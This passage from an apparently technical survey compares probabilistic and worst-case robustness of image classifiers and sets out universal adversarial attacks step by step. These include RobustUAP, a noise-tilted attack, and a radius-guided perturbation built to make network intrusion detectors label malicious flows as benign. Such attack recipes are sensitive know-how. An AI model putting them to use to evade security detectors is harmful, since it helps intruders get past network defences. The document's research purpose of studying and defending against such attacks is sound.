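| CVaR, worst 20% | 4.5 |
| Norm with $q = 10$ | 4.77 |
| EVaR, $\rho = 0.2$ | 5.36 |
| Norm with $q = 100$ | 5.86 |
| Worst loss | 6 |

The choice of $q$ can change which network looks better. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found a mean loss of 0.453 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.733 for one trained on PGD examples. At $q = 10$ the order was reversed, with 0.841 for the ordinary network and 0.734 for the PGD-trained one. At $q = 1{,}000$ the figures were 4.991 and 0.796. A third network, trained on randomly perturbed images, still did better than the PGD-trained one at $q = 10$ but did worse at $q = 100$.

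Robey and colleagues object that a given $q$ has no clear meaning in practice, whereas $\rho$ is a share of perturbations. This argument is fair for evaluation but less convincing for their own training method, where they chose $\rho$ from values up to 4, because a share can't be larger than 1. Larger values of $\rho$ tended to give better results, perhaps because training was unstable at small ones.

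When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, all of these measures can be calculated from $PR(x)$ alone. With $p = 1 - PR(x)$, the $\rho$-essential supremum is 1 if $p$ exceeds $\rho$ and 0 if it doesn't, CVaR is $p/\rho$ capped at 1, and Rice and colleagues' norm is $p^{1/q}$. The measures add information about a single input only if the loss also reflects how wrong the network is.

### What the theorems prove

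Robey and colleagues also argue that tolerating rare failures makes robustness easier to achieve, and support this with two theorems. The first concerns the trade-off with accuracy. It assumes two classes of points, Gaussian clouds of unit spread centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The classifier must be linear, and the perturbations are uniform in an $L_2$ ball whose radius $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\|\mu\|$. The theorem bounds the gap between the lowest possible error rate at tolerance $\rho$ and the lowest possible error rate on unaltered inputs. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero and up to one half, this gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, but at $\rho = 0$ it doesn't shrink.

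The proof uses the flat boundary described earlier. An input passes at tolerance $\rho$ if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least a distance $v_\rho$ from it, where

$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Requiring this margin has the same effect as moving each centre a distance $v_\rho$ towards the other. In high dimensions this shift is small, except at $\rho = 0$, where it is the full $\varepsilon$. Suppose the classes are equally common, with $\|\mu\| = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $d = 3{,}072$. The lowest error rate is 2.3% on unaltered inputs, 2.5% at a tolerance of 1 in 100, 2.9% at a tolerance of 1 in a billion, and 15.9% at $\rho = 0$.

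In this example, however, the classifier with its boundary midway between the two centres is optimal under every objective, so a designer who switches from the ordinary objective to the worst-case one gives up no clean accuracy. The theorem compares how hard the requirements are to meet, and the tolerant requirement is easy because random noise hardly moves an input towards the boundary. A sceptic could take that as a sign that the test is too weak.

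The experiments are better evidence of how much clean accuracy the method loses, since they use real networks and $L_\infty$ noise. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' method reached 93.82% clean accuracy, against 94.38% for ordinary training and 84.38% for training on PGD examples. Its tolerance accuracy at $\rho = 0.01$ was 88.55%, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training.

The second theorem concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to estimate the best achievable error to a given precision. It assumes right-or-wrong loss and a perturbation distribution with a density over the whole budget. For any threshold $\rho_o$ below one half, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\rho_o)$, which is about 20 for a threshold of one in a million. Learning at any tolerance between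 $\rho_o$ and $1-\rho_o$ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. The classifiers differ only in small regions whose combined probability around any input is at most $\rho_o$, so these regions can be ignored at those tolerances.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved a result in the other direction. For every tolerance $\rho$, they constructed a very simple family of classifiers that no proper learner can learn, however many examples it has. The family's VC dimension, the standard measure of its complexity, is at most 1. A proper learner has to choose its answer from the family itself, as ordinary training does. The perturbations in the proof are ordinary uniform noise in a norm ball. The construction proves that such families exist, but not that typical ones behave this way.

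Their construction relies on the pass mark. Around certain points, every classifier in the family already errs on exactly a share $\rho$ of perturbations, so any further error turns a pass into a fail. Raman and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can learn any family of finite VC dimension if the loss has no such cut-off and is instead a Lipschitz function of $PR(x)$, meaning that its slope is bounded. Mean probabilistic robustness meets this condition, as does CVaR with right-or-wrong loss, whose slope is never steeper than $1/\rho$. The learning theory therefore gives more support to averaging failure probabilities than to counting how many inputs pass a tolerance.

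### A test on medical images

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (July 2026) applies the measure to kinds of image corruption that might occur in a hospital. It uses PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, 7,180 of them kept for testing. Two standard networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, classified the images under six kinds of corruption: defocus, motion blur, staining, colour saturation, pixelation and changes in brightness. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 90.68% on uncorrupted images.

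| Corruption | ResNet-18, PR | ResNet-50, PR |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brightness, raised | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Brightness, lowered | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Both networks also performed relatively well under staining and pixelation. ResNet-50 had the higher clean accuracy, but it did much better than the other network only under defocus and raised brightness, and it did very slightly worse under saturation.

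Unlike a single worst-case score, the breakdown by cause shows that a laboratory should address movement and focus before colour. The percentages are not clinical failure rates, though, because the researchers chose the strength of each corruption and didn't estimate how often it occurs. If 1% of a laboratory's images had motion blur this severe, ResNet-18 would misclassify about 0.6% of all the images because of it, but if only one in 10,000 did, the problem would hardly matter. The study uses the *PRBench* protocol of Zhang and colleagues, which leaves out images that the network already gets wrong, so accuracy starts at 100% rather than 90.68% and falls by nearly 60 points under motion blur.

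The study supports the claim that natural disturbances are worth measuring. But it did not measure robust accuracy on the same networks, so it can't show that probabilistic robustness predicts clinical problems better than a worst-case test would.

### Attackers do not draw at random

The obvious objection is that the argument above assumes nobody chose the perturbation, and a network that does well under that assumption can still fail against an attacker. In Robey and colleagues' own results, their CIFAR-10 network had the best tolerance accuracy of all the methods they compared, but its accuracy against PGD was 0.71%, lower than the ordinary network's.

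Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary. Zhang and colleagues likewise present *PRASS* as a complement to adversarial risk. Zhao links robust accuracy to a system's security and probabilistic robustness to its safety.

This reply holds for a microscope in a laboratory or a sensor inside an engine. It is weaker for a self-driving car, which faces both rain and vandals, so its maker would need both measurements.

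An attacker with no skill can defeat a generous tolerance. Raman and colleagues describe a "lazy adversary" who samples a perturbation at random. If an input only just passes at a tolerance of $\rho = 0.01$, one perturbation in 100 causes an error, so a lazy adversary with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one error.

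## The case for attacks that optimise a probability of failure

The lazy adversary depends on luck, but an attacker who can compute the network's gradients can search for a perturbation that has a high probability of causing errors under conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. The attacker may not know which input will arrive, and the perturbation may change before it reaches the network, for example because of noise in a radio channel or because a sticker on a lens was placed crookedly. Universal attacks deal with the unknown input, and two newer methods also randomly change the perturbation during the search.

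### From single corrections to average loss

In symbols, the norm limit and the minimum fooling rate that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues required are

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x+\delta)\ne h(x)\big]\ge 1-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the share of images that may keep their original predictions. The search starts with $\delta = 0$ and goes through a set of training images. If adding $\delta$ already changes the prediction for an image, the attacker skips it. Otherwise the attacker computes the smallest further change that carries the perturbed image across a decision boundary, adds this change to $\delta$, and projects the result back inside the budget. Each correction can undo earlier successes, so the attacker makes several passes and stops when the fooling rate on the training images reaches the target.

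Although $\delta$ is a sum of corrections for particular images, it also fools the network on other images. For one network, a perturbation computed from only 500 ImageNet photographs, one for every two classes, fooled the network on more than 30% of new photographs. A perturbation can also fool networks it was not computed for. The one computed for VGG-19 had a fooling rate of at least 53.6% on each of the five other networks tested, although the rates for GoogLeNet's perturbation were only 39% to 46%. Changing the order of the images produced quite different perturbations for the same network, so there are many solutions. Retraining a network on perturbed images reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

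Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that this search is slow, because it solves a separate problem for each image, and that nothing guarantees it will converge. They maximise the average loss directly:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\,\beta\}.$$

The search is PGD with one shared $\delta$, and each step follows the gradient of the average loss over a batch of images.

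The cap $\beta$ is needed because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 60 on one image and 0.1 on nine others, while a second gives a loss of 3 on all ten. A loss of 3 means the true label has a probability of only 5%, so with ten classes the second perturbation fools the network on every image. The first fools it on only one, yet has the higher average loss, 6.09 against 3. With a cap of 5, the averages become 0.59 and 3, so the attacker prefers the second perturbation.

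On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this method reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to between 13% and 14% with three of the four optimisers that Shafahi and colleagues tried. Plain gradient ascent reduced it only to 42.56%. On ImageNet, they reduced several networks' accuracy to below 20% and computed the perturbation 13 times faster than the 2016 algorithm.

Those networks had no defence, whereas a CIFAR-10 network trained on ordinary PGD examples kept 86.1% accuracy under a universal perturbation, close to its clean accuracy of 87.25%. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the same training method, so an attacker who must use one perturbation for every input can be far weaker than one who tailors it to each input. Training directly against a universal perturbation gave higher accuracy, at 91.8% under attack and 93.5% clean.

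Both search methods have a probability over inputs as their objective. For the 2016 algorithm it is the fooling rate, and for Shafahi and colleagues' method it is the error rate $1 - A(\delta)$, with the capped loss as a smooth substitute. An attack can therefore be probabilistic without using $PR(x)$. However, neither method uses a probability over perturbations. Each returns one exact pattern, and neither objective accounts for the pattern reaching the model slightly altered.

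### Perturbations that change on the way

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024; first posted in 2022) describes an attacker who doesn't know the inputs in advance, can only add a perturbation to them, and can't control how the environment changes that perturbation. For example, a sticker on a camera may lose contrast in bad weather, and a transmitted signal picks up noise.

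Let $U(\delta)$ be the fooling rate of $\delta$, and let $t$ be a random transformation, such as a rotation of up to 20 degrees, which acts on the perturbation and leaves the image alone. Xu and Singh measure how often the transformed perturbation still has a fooling rate above a threshold $\gamma$:

$$S(\delta)=\mathbb{P}_{t}\big[U(t(\delta))>\gamma\big].$$

If a perturbation has fooling rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% under four equally likely rotations, then $S$ is 75% at $\gamma = 0.6$. $S$ resembles tolerance accuracy with the roles of inputs and perturbations exchanged. Tolerance accuracy is the proportion of inputs that withstand enough perturbations, while $S$ is the proportion of a perturbation's versions that fool the network on enough inputs.

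The attacker can't try every rotation, so Xu and Singh estimate $S$ from $n$ independent random transformations. Their theorem concerns a given perturbation and a finite set of inputs. If

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi},$$

then with probability at least $1-\phi$ the estimate is within $\psi$ of the true value. They set both numbers to 0.05, which gives $n = 738$. The bound is a standard one for repeated yes-or-no trials, so $n$ doesn't depend on the network or the size of the images. An error of five percentage points hardly matters to an attacker who wants a success rate near 90%, though it would be hopeless for measuring a failure rate of one in a million.

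The search, RobustUAP, uses this estimate to decide when to stop:

1. Take a batch of images and draw 738 random transformations.
2. Estimate $S(\delta)$ on the batch. If it exceeds a chosen level $\zeta$, go on to the next batch.
3. If it doesn't, take PGD steps that raise the loss averaged over all pairs of images and transformations, and continue until the estimate exceeds $\zeta$.
4. Add the resulting update to $\delta$ and project it back inside the budget.
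5. After the last batch, estimate $S(\delta)$ on the whole training set. Stop if it exceeds $\zeta$, and start another pass if it doesn't.

The average loss determines the direction of each step, and the probability $S$ determines only how long the search continues. $S$ counts how many transformations exceed a threshold, so a tiny change in $\delta$ usually leaves it unchanged and its gradient gives no useful direction. The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality in the stopping rule, but the text is clear.

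The theorem also applies to fewer cases than the method. It needs a known distribution from which the attacker can sample altered perturbations. Uniform random noise qualifies, but Xu and Singh say they don't have the same guarantee for rotations and the other transformations in their main experiments. The stated confidence also applies to only one estimate, and a search that tests many candidates and stops at the first success is more likely to stop on a lucky draw. Their published results avoid this problem because they come from separate measurements on 1,000 test images.

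Xu and Singh compared RobustUAP with three other methods. The first is the 2016 algorithm, and the second is the same algorithm with the added requirement that each correction survive random transformations. The third uses gradient ascent with momentum to maximise the loss averaged over images and transformations. It combines universal perturbations with Expectation over Transformation, a 2018 technique that other researchers had used to print objects that fool a network under many viewing conditions. The table gives $S$ at $\gamma = 0.6$.

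| Dataset and random changes | 2016 algorithm | 2016 algorithm, robust corrections | Gradient ascent | RobustUAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 2.9% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet, small shifts | 35.9% | 38.8% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet, scaling, rotation up to 5°, brightness | 22.3% | 43.7% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, all five kinds of change | 0.0% | 2.9% | 63.1% | 86.4% |
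| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30°, brightness | 0.0% | 2.9% | 64.1% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2°, shear | 42.7% | 52.4% | 88.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, all five kinds of change | 0.0% | 7.8% | 58.3% | 79.6% |

The largest improvement comes from including random transformations in the loss, which plain gradient ascent also does. RobustUAP improves on gradient ascent by up to 23 points, but takes four times as long. When Xu and Singh restricted RobustUAP to the same computing time, its lead on ImageNet shrank to 3 points for rotation, 9 points for all five changes together, and less than one point in the other two cases. Given extra time, gradient ascent still levelled off below RobustUAP's results. So the stopping rule and inner loop seem to help mainly by letting the attack keep improving with more computation.

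For attackers who do not know which transformations to expect, Xu and Singh trained a perturbation on random mixtures of three basic operations on an image's frequencies, geometry and colours. It scored 78.8% under simulated fog and 73.3% under JPEG compression, although it was trained on neither. A perturbation trained on fog alone scored 95.2% under fog but only 3.9% under JPEG compression, so an attack's performance depends heavily on the random changes used in training.

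Perturbations made for one network also kept some of their robustness on others. One made for Inception-v3 scored 65.2% on MobileNet, another convolutional network, and 35.1% on a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. Later work on transfer includes *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which offers a collection of universal perturbations against CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

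Xu and Singh could not print a transparent sticker, so their image results are all simulated, but they did test a real radio system called FIRE. It runs at a mobile base station and predicts the state of the channel to a phone so that the phone doesn't have to report it. The attacker transmits a perturbation over the air without seeing the signals it will combine with. A perturbation designed to be robust to the channel reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's prediction by a median of 4.06 decibels. A standard universal perturbation reduced it by 1.91, barely more than the 1.84 for plain Gaussian noise.

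Adversarial training largely stops the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, $S$ was 0.2% and clean accuracy was 83.5%. Training against robust universal perturbations gave an $S$ of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 90.1%, and took 12 minutes instead of 48.

### Noise that leans towards an attack

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) studies perturbations tailored to each input and asks whether a successful attack reveals anything about random perturbations of the same size. Rossolini tested ResNet-50 on up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Even by this measure, random search found errors on far fewer images than gradient attacks did, except at large budgets.

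To connect the two, Rossolini mixes them. Let $v$ be the direction of an adversarial perturbation $\delta$, scaled to length 1, and let $z$ be standard Gaussian noise in all $D$ dimensions of the input. A random draw is $\kappa v + z$, rescaled to the same size as $\delta$. The measure, which the second version of the paper calls directional perturbation risk, is the probability that such a draw causes an error:

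$$R_\kappa = \mathbb{P}_{z}\big[h(x+\eta)\ne y\big],\qquad \eta = \|\delta\|_p\,\frac{\kappa v+z}{\|\kappa v+z\|_p}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$ the draw is pure noise, and $R_0$ equals $1 - PR(x)$ for noise of a fixed size. As $\kappa$ grows, the draws concentrate around the adversarial direction, and the average of $R_\kappa$ over inputs approaches the attack's ordinary success rate.

Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions has length about $\sqrt{D}$, so the tilt is slight when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{D}$. Rossolini takes $\kappa^* = D^{1/4}$ as a reference. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, $D$ is 150,528, $\sqrt{D}$ is 388 and $\kappa^*$ is just under 20. The angle between a draw and $v$ is then about 87 degrees, compared with 90 for pure noise.

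Rossolini's directional noisy (DN) attack aims for a high $R_\kappa$. Its first step averages the loss gradient over ten random points within the budget. Each later step draws ten noisy perturbations that lean towards the current direction, with $\kappa$ set to 100, and averages the gradients at those points. It then combines this average with the previous steps' direction (momentum), and moves and projects as in PGD. Like RobustUAP, the attack uses the gradient of an average loss instead of the gradient of the probability in its objective.

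Rossolini compared DN with five other attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM takes a single gradient step. MI-FGSM takes several steps with momentum, and PGN adds noise and a penalty on sharp curvature. The number after PGD is its number of steps. These are the results at 4/255 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50, success | ResNet-50, mean $R$ at $\kappa^*$ | ViT-B, success | ViT-B, mean $R$ at $\kappa^*$ |
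|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.0% | 0.106 | 78.2% | 0.045 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 0.094 | 64.5% | 0.045 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 0.079 | 95.5% | 0.038 |
| PGN | 100% | 0.061 | 97.7% | 0.032 |
| PGD-5 | 99.9% | 0.026 | 96.2% | 0.017 |
| PGD-20 | 100% | 0.015 | 99.7% | 0.009 |

On ResNet-50, DN's success rate is one point lower than PGD-20's, but its score on the noise measure is seven times as high. To raise the mean risk to 25%, $\kappa$ had to reach 41 for DN and 244 for PGD-20. More PGD steps made the score worse because they find points with a higher loss that tilted noise reaches less often.

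The trade-off is much less attractive on ViT-B, where DN fails on more than a fifth of the images on which it should have fooled the network, and PGD-20 fails on almost none. With an $L_2$ budget of 2, DN's success rate was 59.5% and PGD-20's was 91.4%. PGD is the better choice for an attacker who can deliver an exact perturbation to such a network. In both versions of the paper, the results table gives FGSM a score of 0.062 and DN 0.061 on ViT-B at an $L_2$ budget of 1, although the text says that DN has the highest score in every configuration.

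FGSM's results suggest that much of DN's advantage over PGD can be achieved without noise. FGSM uses one gradient where DN uses a hundred, and reaches 0.094 on ResNet-50. MI-FGSM, which has momentum but draws no random perturbations, scores five times as high as PGD-20. Rossolini doesn't report DN without momentum, so it is hard to tell how much the sampling contributes.

Varying the tilt inside the attack gives a cleaner test. Rossolini ran DN at several tilts on a ResNet-32, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When the tilt rose from 10 to 100, the success rate rose from 93% to 99.9% and the score at $\kappa^*$ fell from 0.13 to 0.097. Sampling more widely, with a lower tilt, therefore produces perturbations that are modestly better under noise and modestly worse as exact attacks.

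The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 0.106 does not mean that 10.6% of random perturbations cause errors, because the noise at $\kappa^*$ is tilted far more than uniform noise would be. The tilt is about twenty times the typical chance alignment in so many dimensions, and a uniform draw would be tilted that far with a probability below 1 in $10^{80}$, although a draw at 87 degrees looks like noise and Rossolini describes $\kappa^*$ as statistically plausible under uniform noise. The $L_\infty$ norm adds a further complication, because rescaling the noise brings only its largest entry up to the limit and leaves a typical entry at about a sixth of it, whereas FGSM moves essentially every entry all the way to the limit.

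Rossolini defends $\kappa^*$ by noting that the images with the highest risk under pure noise also tend to have the highest risk under slightly tilted noise. This rank correlation is still relatively high at $\kappa^*$, though it is beginning to fall quickly. That supports using the score to rank images, which is a weaker use than estimating how often they will fail. The ranking may be useful in practice, because at low $\kappa$ the high-risk images were mostly ones on which the network had low confidence even without a perturbation.

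### Why a broad failure region should help

Both methods rest on the idea that an adversarial example surrounded by other failures should be more robust than an isolated one. If every point within a distance $k$ of $x+\delta$ causes an error, any later change shorter than $k$ leaves the attack intact, whether it comes from noise, a slight transformation or a small difference in the input. If $x+\delta$ is at the end of a thin spike of failures, almost any change will restore the correct answer. Averaging the loss over random changes favours the broad region, because a spike contributes little to the average. An ordinary attack counts either point as one success, so it has no such preference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack on intrusion detectors relies on similar reasoning.

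Xu and Singh's results fit this argument well for changes that the attacker included in the search. Rossolini's are harder to interpret, because a low $R_\kappa$ has another possible cause. Take an $L_2$ budget and a flat boundary at distance $b$ from the input, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between $v$ and the shortest path to the boundary. For small $\kappa$,

$$R_\kappa \approx \Phi\!\left(\kappa\cos\alpha-\frac{b\sqrt{D}}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

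At $\kappa = 0$ this reduces to the formula for uniform noise given earlier. If the boundary is at 4% of the length of $\delta$, an attack straight towards it scores almost 1 at $\kappa^*$, while an attack at 45 degrees scores about 0.05. Both end deep inside the same failure region, which is as broad as a region can be. PGD-20 may therefore score low because it finds spikes, as Rossolini concludes, or only because its later steps take it away from the shortest path.

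A perturbation can also be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. The 2016 algorithm produces perturbations that work on most images, but when Xu and Singh randomly rotated them by up to 20 degrees, none of the versions they sampled passed their threshold. Part of the reason is that rotating a fine pattern by 20 degrees changes nearly every pixel in it.

Different inputs are even further apart. If two CIFAR-10 photographs differ by an average of 0.2 per pixel value, the $L_2$ distance between them is at least 11, whereas a perturbation at 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. A failure region of ordinary size around one photograph therefore does not reach the other. A universal perturbation needs many inputs to have decision boundaries in similar directions, and wide failure regions around each input are not enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found some sign of this shared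 structure, as their perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

PGN does not fit the argument well. It penalises sharp curvature because flat maxima of the loss tend to transfer better between networks. On ResNet-50 in Rossolini's table, it scored 0.061, below both MI-FGSM and the single-step FGSM. It should have scored near the top if flatness, transfer and resistance to noise all came from the same broad regions.

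## A universal attack guided by probabilistic robustness

Xu and Singh's attack and Rossolini's both favour broad failure regions indirectly, by averaging the loss over random changes. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack targets breadth directly. It is designed to fool network intrusion detectors, which label each network connection, or flow, as benign or malicious, into labelling malicious flows as benign. The attack estimates how far a failure region extends around an adversarial example, then uses the gradient of that distance to update a universal perturbation.

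This distance is the all-adversarial radius $k$, the radius of the largest ball around an adversarial example in which every point causes an error. The concept comes from research on defence.

### The widest peak

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation with the highest loss for each training input. Zhao argued in 2025 that raising $PR(x)$ requires a different example. The loss around an input is like a landscape with adversarial examples on the peaks, and the highest point may be on a narrow peak that random perturbations rarely hit. Zhao proposed training on an example from the widest peak instead, because correcting the network there should also correct it on many neighbouring points. If the highest peak is also the widest, both methods may choose the same example.

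Written as a training objective, the proposal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ PR(x+\delta,\,k)=0} k\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $PR(x+\delta, k)$ is the probability of a correct answer under random noise of radius $k$ around $x+\delta$. The inner maximum looks for the adversarial example with the widest ball of failures around it. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to shrink that ball.

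The condition $PR(x+\delta,k)=0$ has this meaning only if "correct" refers to the true label of $x$. Zhao's general definition instead compares each prediction with the prediction at the centre of the noise, which here is already an adversarial example. Under that definition, the condition would require the noise to change the wrong prediction every time. Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench* restates the objective with the true label, which fits the objective's purpose.

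Zhao considered the objective intractable to solve exactly and left numerical methods to later work. In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an approximate search. They run PGD from several starting points to collect adversarial examples on different peaks. From each one they follow the gradient downhill to the decision boundary, and they train on the example farthest from its boundary.

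This search can only choose among peaks that PGD has found. If a random start has a 5% chance of leading to a particular peak, ten starts will all miss it about 60% of the time. The search is also slow. For one CIFAR-10 network, *PRBench* reports 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for adversarial training with PGD and 3 for ordinary training.

### From one adversarial example to a ball of inputs

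The 2026 attack uses the same radius for the opposite purpose. Hongsen Zhang led the attack paper, and Yi Zhang, who led the work on the training method, co-wrote it. The rationale for the attack is a short geometric argument.

Suppose that $PR(x+\delta, k)=0$, so that the detector gives the wrong answer everywhere in the ball of radius $k$ around $x+\delta$. Take any other input $x'$ within a distance $k$ of $x$. Adding the same $\delta$ to both inputs leaves the distance between them unchanged, so $x'+\delta$ is within $k$ of $x+\delta$ and therefore inside the ball of failures:

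$$\|x'-x\|\le k\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x'+\delta)\ne y.$$

A perturbation computed for $x$ thus works on every input with the same label in the ball of radius $k$ around $x$. Zhang and colleagues call this ball the "misclassification-guaranteed" region. They reason that a larger $k$ enlarges this region, so the perturbation should fool the model on more of the input space, as a universal attack requires.

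The implication is sound, but whether a larger region means more fooled flows also depends on how many malicious flows the region contains, which the argument does not establish.

### How the attack updates the shared perturbation

The attacker has full access to the detector, including its gradients. The search starts with a universal perturbation $u=0$ and goes through a seed set of about 600 training flows in random order, up to 20 times. As in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2016 algorithm, the attacker skips a flow if $u$ already changes its label. Otherwise the attacker computes a correction in four stages:

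1. **Run PGD ten times.** The first run starts at the flow $x$ and the other nine start at random points within the budget. Those nine also use slightly different budgets, step sizes and numbers of steps, so that they don't all end on the same peak. Each run has about 50 steps.
2. **Estimate $k$ for each result.** From the adversarial example $x_i^{\text{adv}}$, take up to 50 steps that reduce the loss for the true label, and stop at the first point $x_i'$ that the detector labels correctly. The estimate is $\hat{k}_i=\|x_i^{\text{adv}}-x_i'\|_2$.
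3. **Choose the largest.** Set $k^*=\max_i \hat{k}_i$.
4. **Follow the gradient of $k^*$.** Compute $g=\nabla_x k^*$, the direction in which a change to $x$ would increase the radius fastest, and use it to update $u$.

The update is

$$u\ \leftarrow\ \Pi\!\left(u+\varepsilon\,\frac{m\odot g}{\|m\odot g\|_2}\right).$$

The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each feature that the attacker may change and a 0 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. To keep altered flows realistic, the attack changes only five of the 76 features directly, recalculates eight more from them and leaves the rest unchanged.

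The earlier training method stops at stage 3. Zhang and colleagues added stage 4 because choosing among a few candidates limits how large a radius the search can find, whereas a gradient can lead to perturbations beyond those candidates. The exact radius depends only on the sum $x+\delta$, so a small change to the input affects it in the same way as an equal change to the perturbation. A gradient with respect to $x$ can therefore serve as an update to $u$.

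The geometric argument requires the exact radius $k$, but the search only produces an estimate, $\hat{k}$. The ball of failures can't extend past a correctly labelled point, so the distance to any such point is an upper limit on $k$. A closer one may exist, so an attacker who relies on $\hat{k}$ may overestimate the guaranteed region. The search takes at most 50 steps of length $\varepsilon/50$, so $\hat{k}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. If the search runs out of steps before it reaches a correctly labelled point, it records the distance travelled, and the true radius may be larger or smaller.

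One correction can take about 1,000 gradient evaluations, half in PGD and half in the search for the boundary, compared with one evaluation for an attack that uses a single gradient step per correction.

Two details of the update affect the result. First, the pseudocode for this attack computes each correction from the original flow, whereas the 2016 algorithm computes it from the already perturbed input. Second, each correction has the full length $\varepsilon$. Once $u$ has reached that length, adding a correction turns $u$ halfway towards the correction's direction, so the latest flow influences the direction of $u$ as much as all the earlier flows together.

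### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each flow has two features, the attacker can change both, and the budget is $\varepsilon = 1$. A malicious flow $x$ is at $(0,0)$. The detector wrongly outputs "benign" in a small disc of radius 0.1 centred at $(0.8,-0.5)$, where the loss is highest, and in the large region of points $(a,b)$ above the line $0.6a+0.8b=0.4$.

One PGD run ends at the centre of the disc, on the tallest peak, where the all-adversarial radius is 0.1. Another run stops at $(0,1)$ in the large region. This point is $0.8-0.4=0.4$ from the line, so the attack selects it.

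Moving straight away from the line increases the distance fastest, so the gradient of $k$ is $(0.6,0.8)$. This vector has length 1. It is the first correction, so it becomes the universal perturbation. The radius rises to $1-0.4=0.6$. A second malicious flow at $(-0.3,-0.4)$, a distance of 0.5 from $x$, shows the benefit.

| Perturbation | Radius $k$ | Fools the detector at $(0,0)$? | Fools it at $(-0.3,-0.4)$? |
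|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest peak, $(0.8,-0.5)$ | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Widest candidate, $(0,1)$ | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| After the gradient step, $(0.6,0.8)$ | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

Now suppose another flow in the seed set gives the correction $(1,0)$. The sum is $(1.6,0.8)$, and projecting it back to length 1 gives about $(0.89,0.45)$. The detector still mislabels $x$, but the radius falls to 0.49 and the flow at $(-0.3,-0.4)$ again gets the correct label.

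The example uses exact distances and a flat boundary. The real attack differentiates through its estimate of $k$, whose gradient may not point directly away from the nearest boundary.

### Moving the budget to influential features

Zhang and colleagues' second version, PX-UAP, starts from the finished perturbation and gives more of the budget to features that strongly influence the detector. It measures influence with Integrated Gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its input features.

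Let $F$ be the network's score for "benign" and let $x^0$ be a baseline input. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+t(x-x^0)\big)\,dt.$$

The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x^0)$, a property called completeness. For example, if $F(a,b)=ab$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,2)$, then each feature gets a score of 1, and the total is $F(1,2)-F(0,0)=2$.

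The attacker approximates the integral with 500 points and averages the scores over 10,000 training flows. Dividing by the largest absolute score puts them between −1 and 1. The attacker then keeps the scores of the top few features and sets the others to zero. A softmax turns the resulting scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Scores of 1, −1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Finally, the attacker multiplies each entry of the perturbation by its weight and rescales the result to the budget. The adjustment is moderate because the scores range only from −1 to 1, so no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another.

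Zhang and colleagues justify the softmax by treating the weights as a way to divide a fixed budget. They look for weights that maximise

$$\sum_i s_i w_i+\tau H(w),\qquad H(w)=-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i.$$

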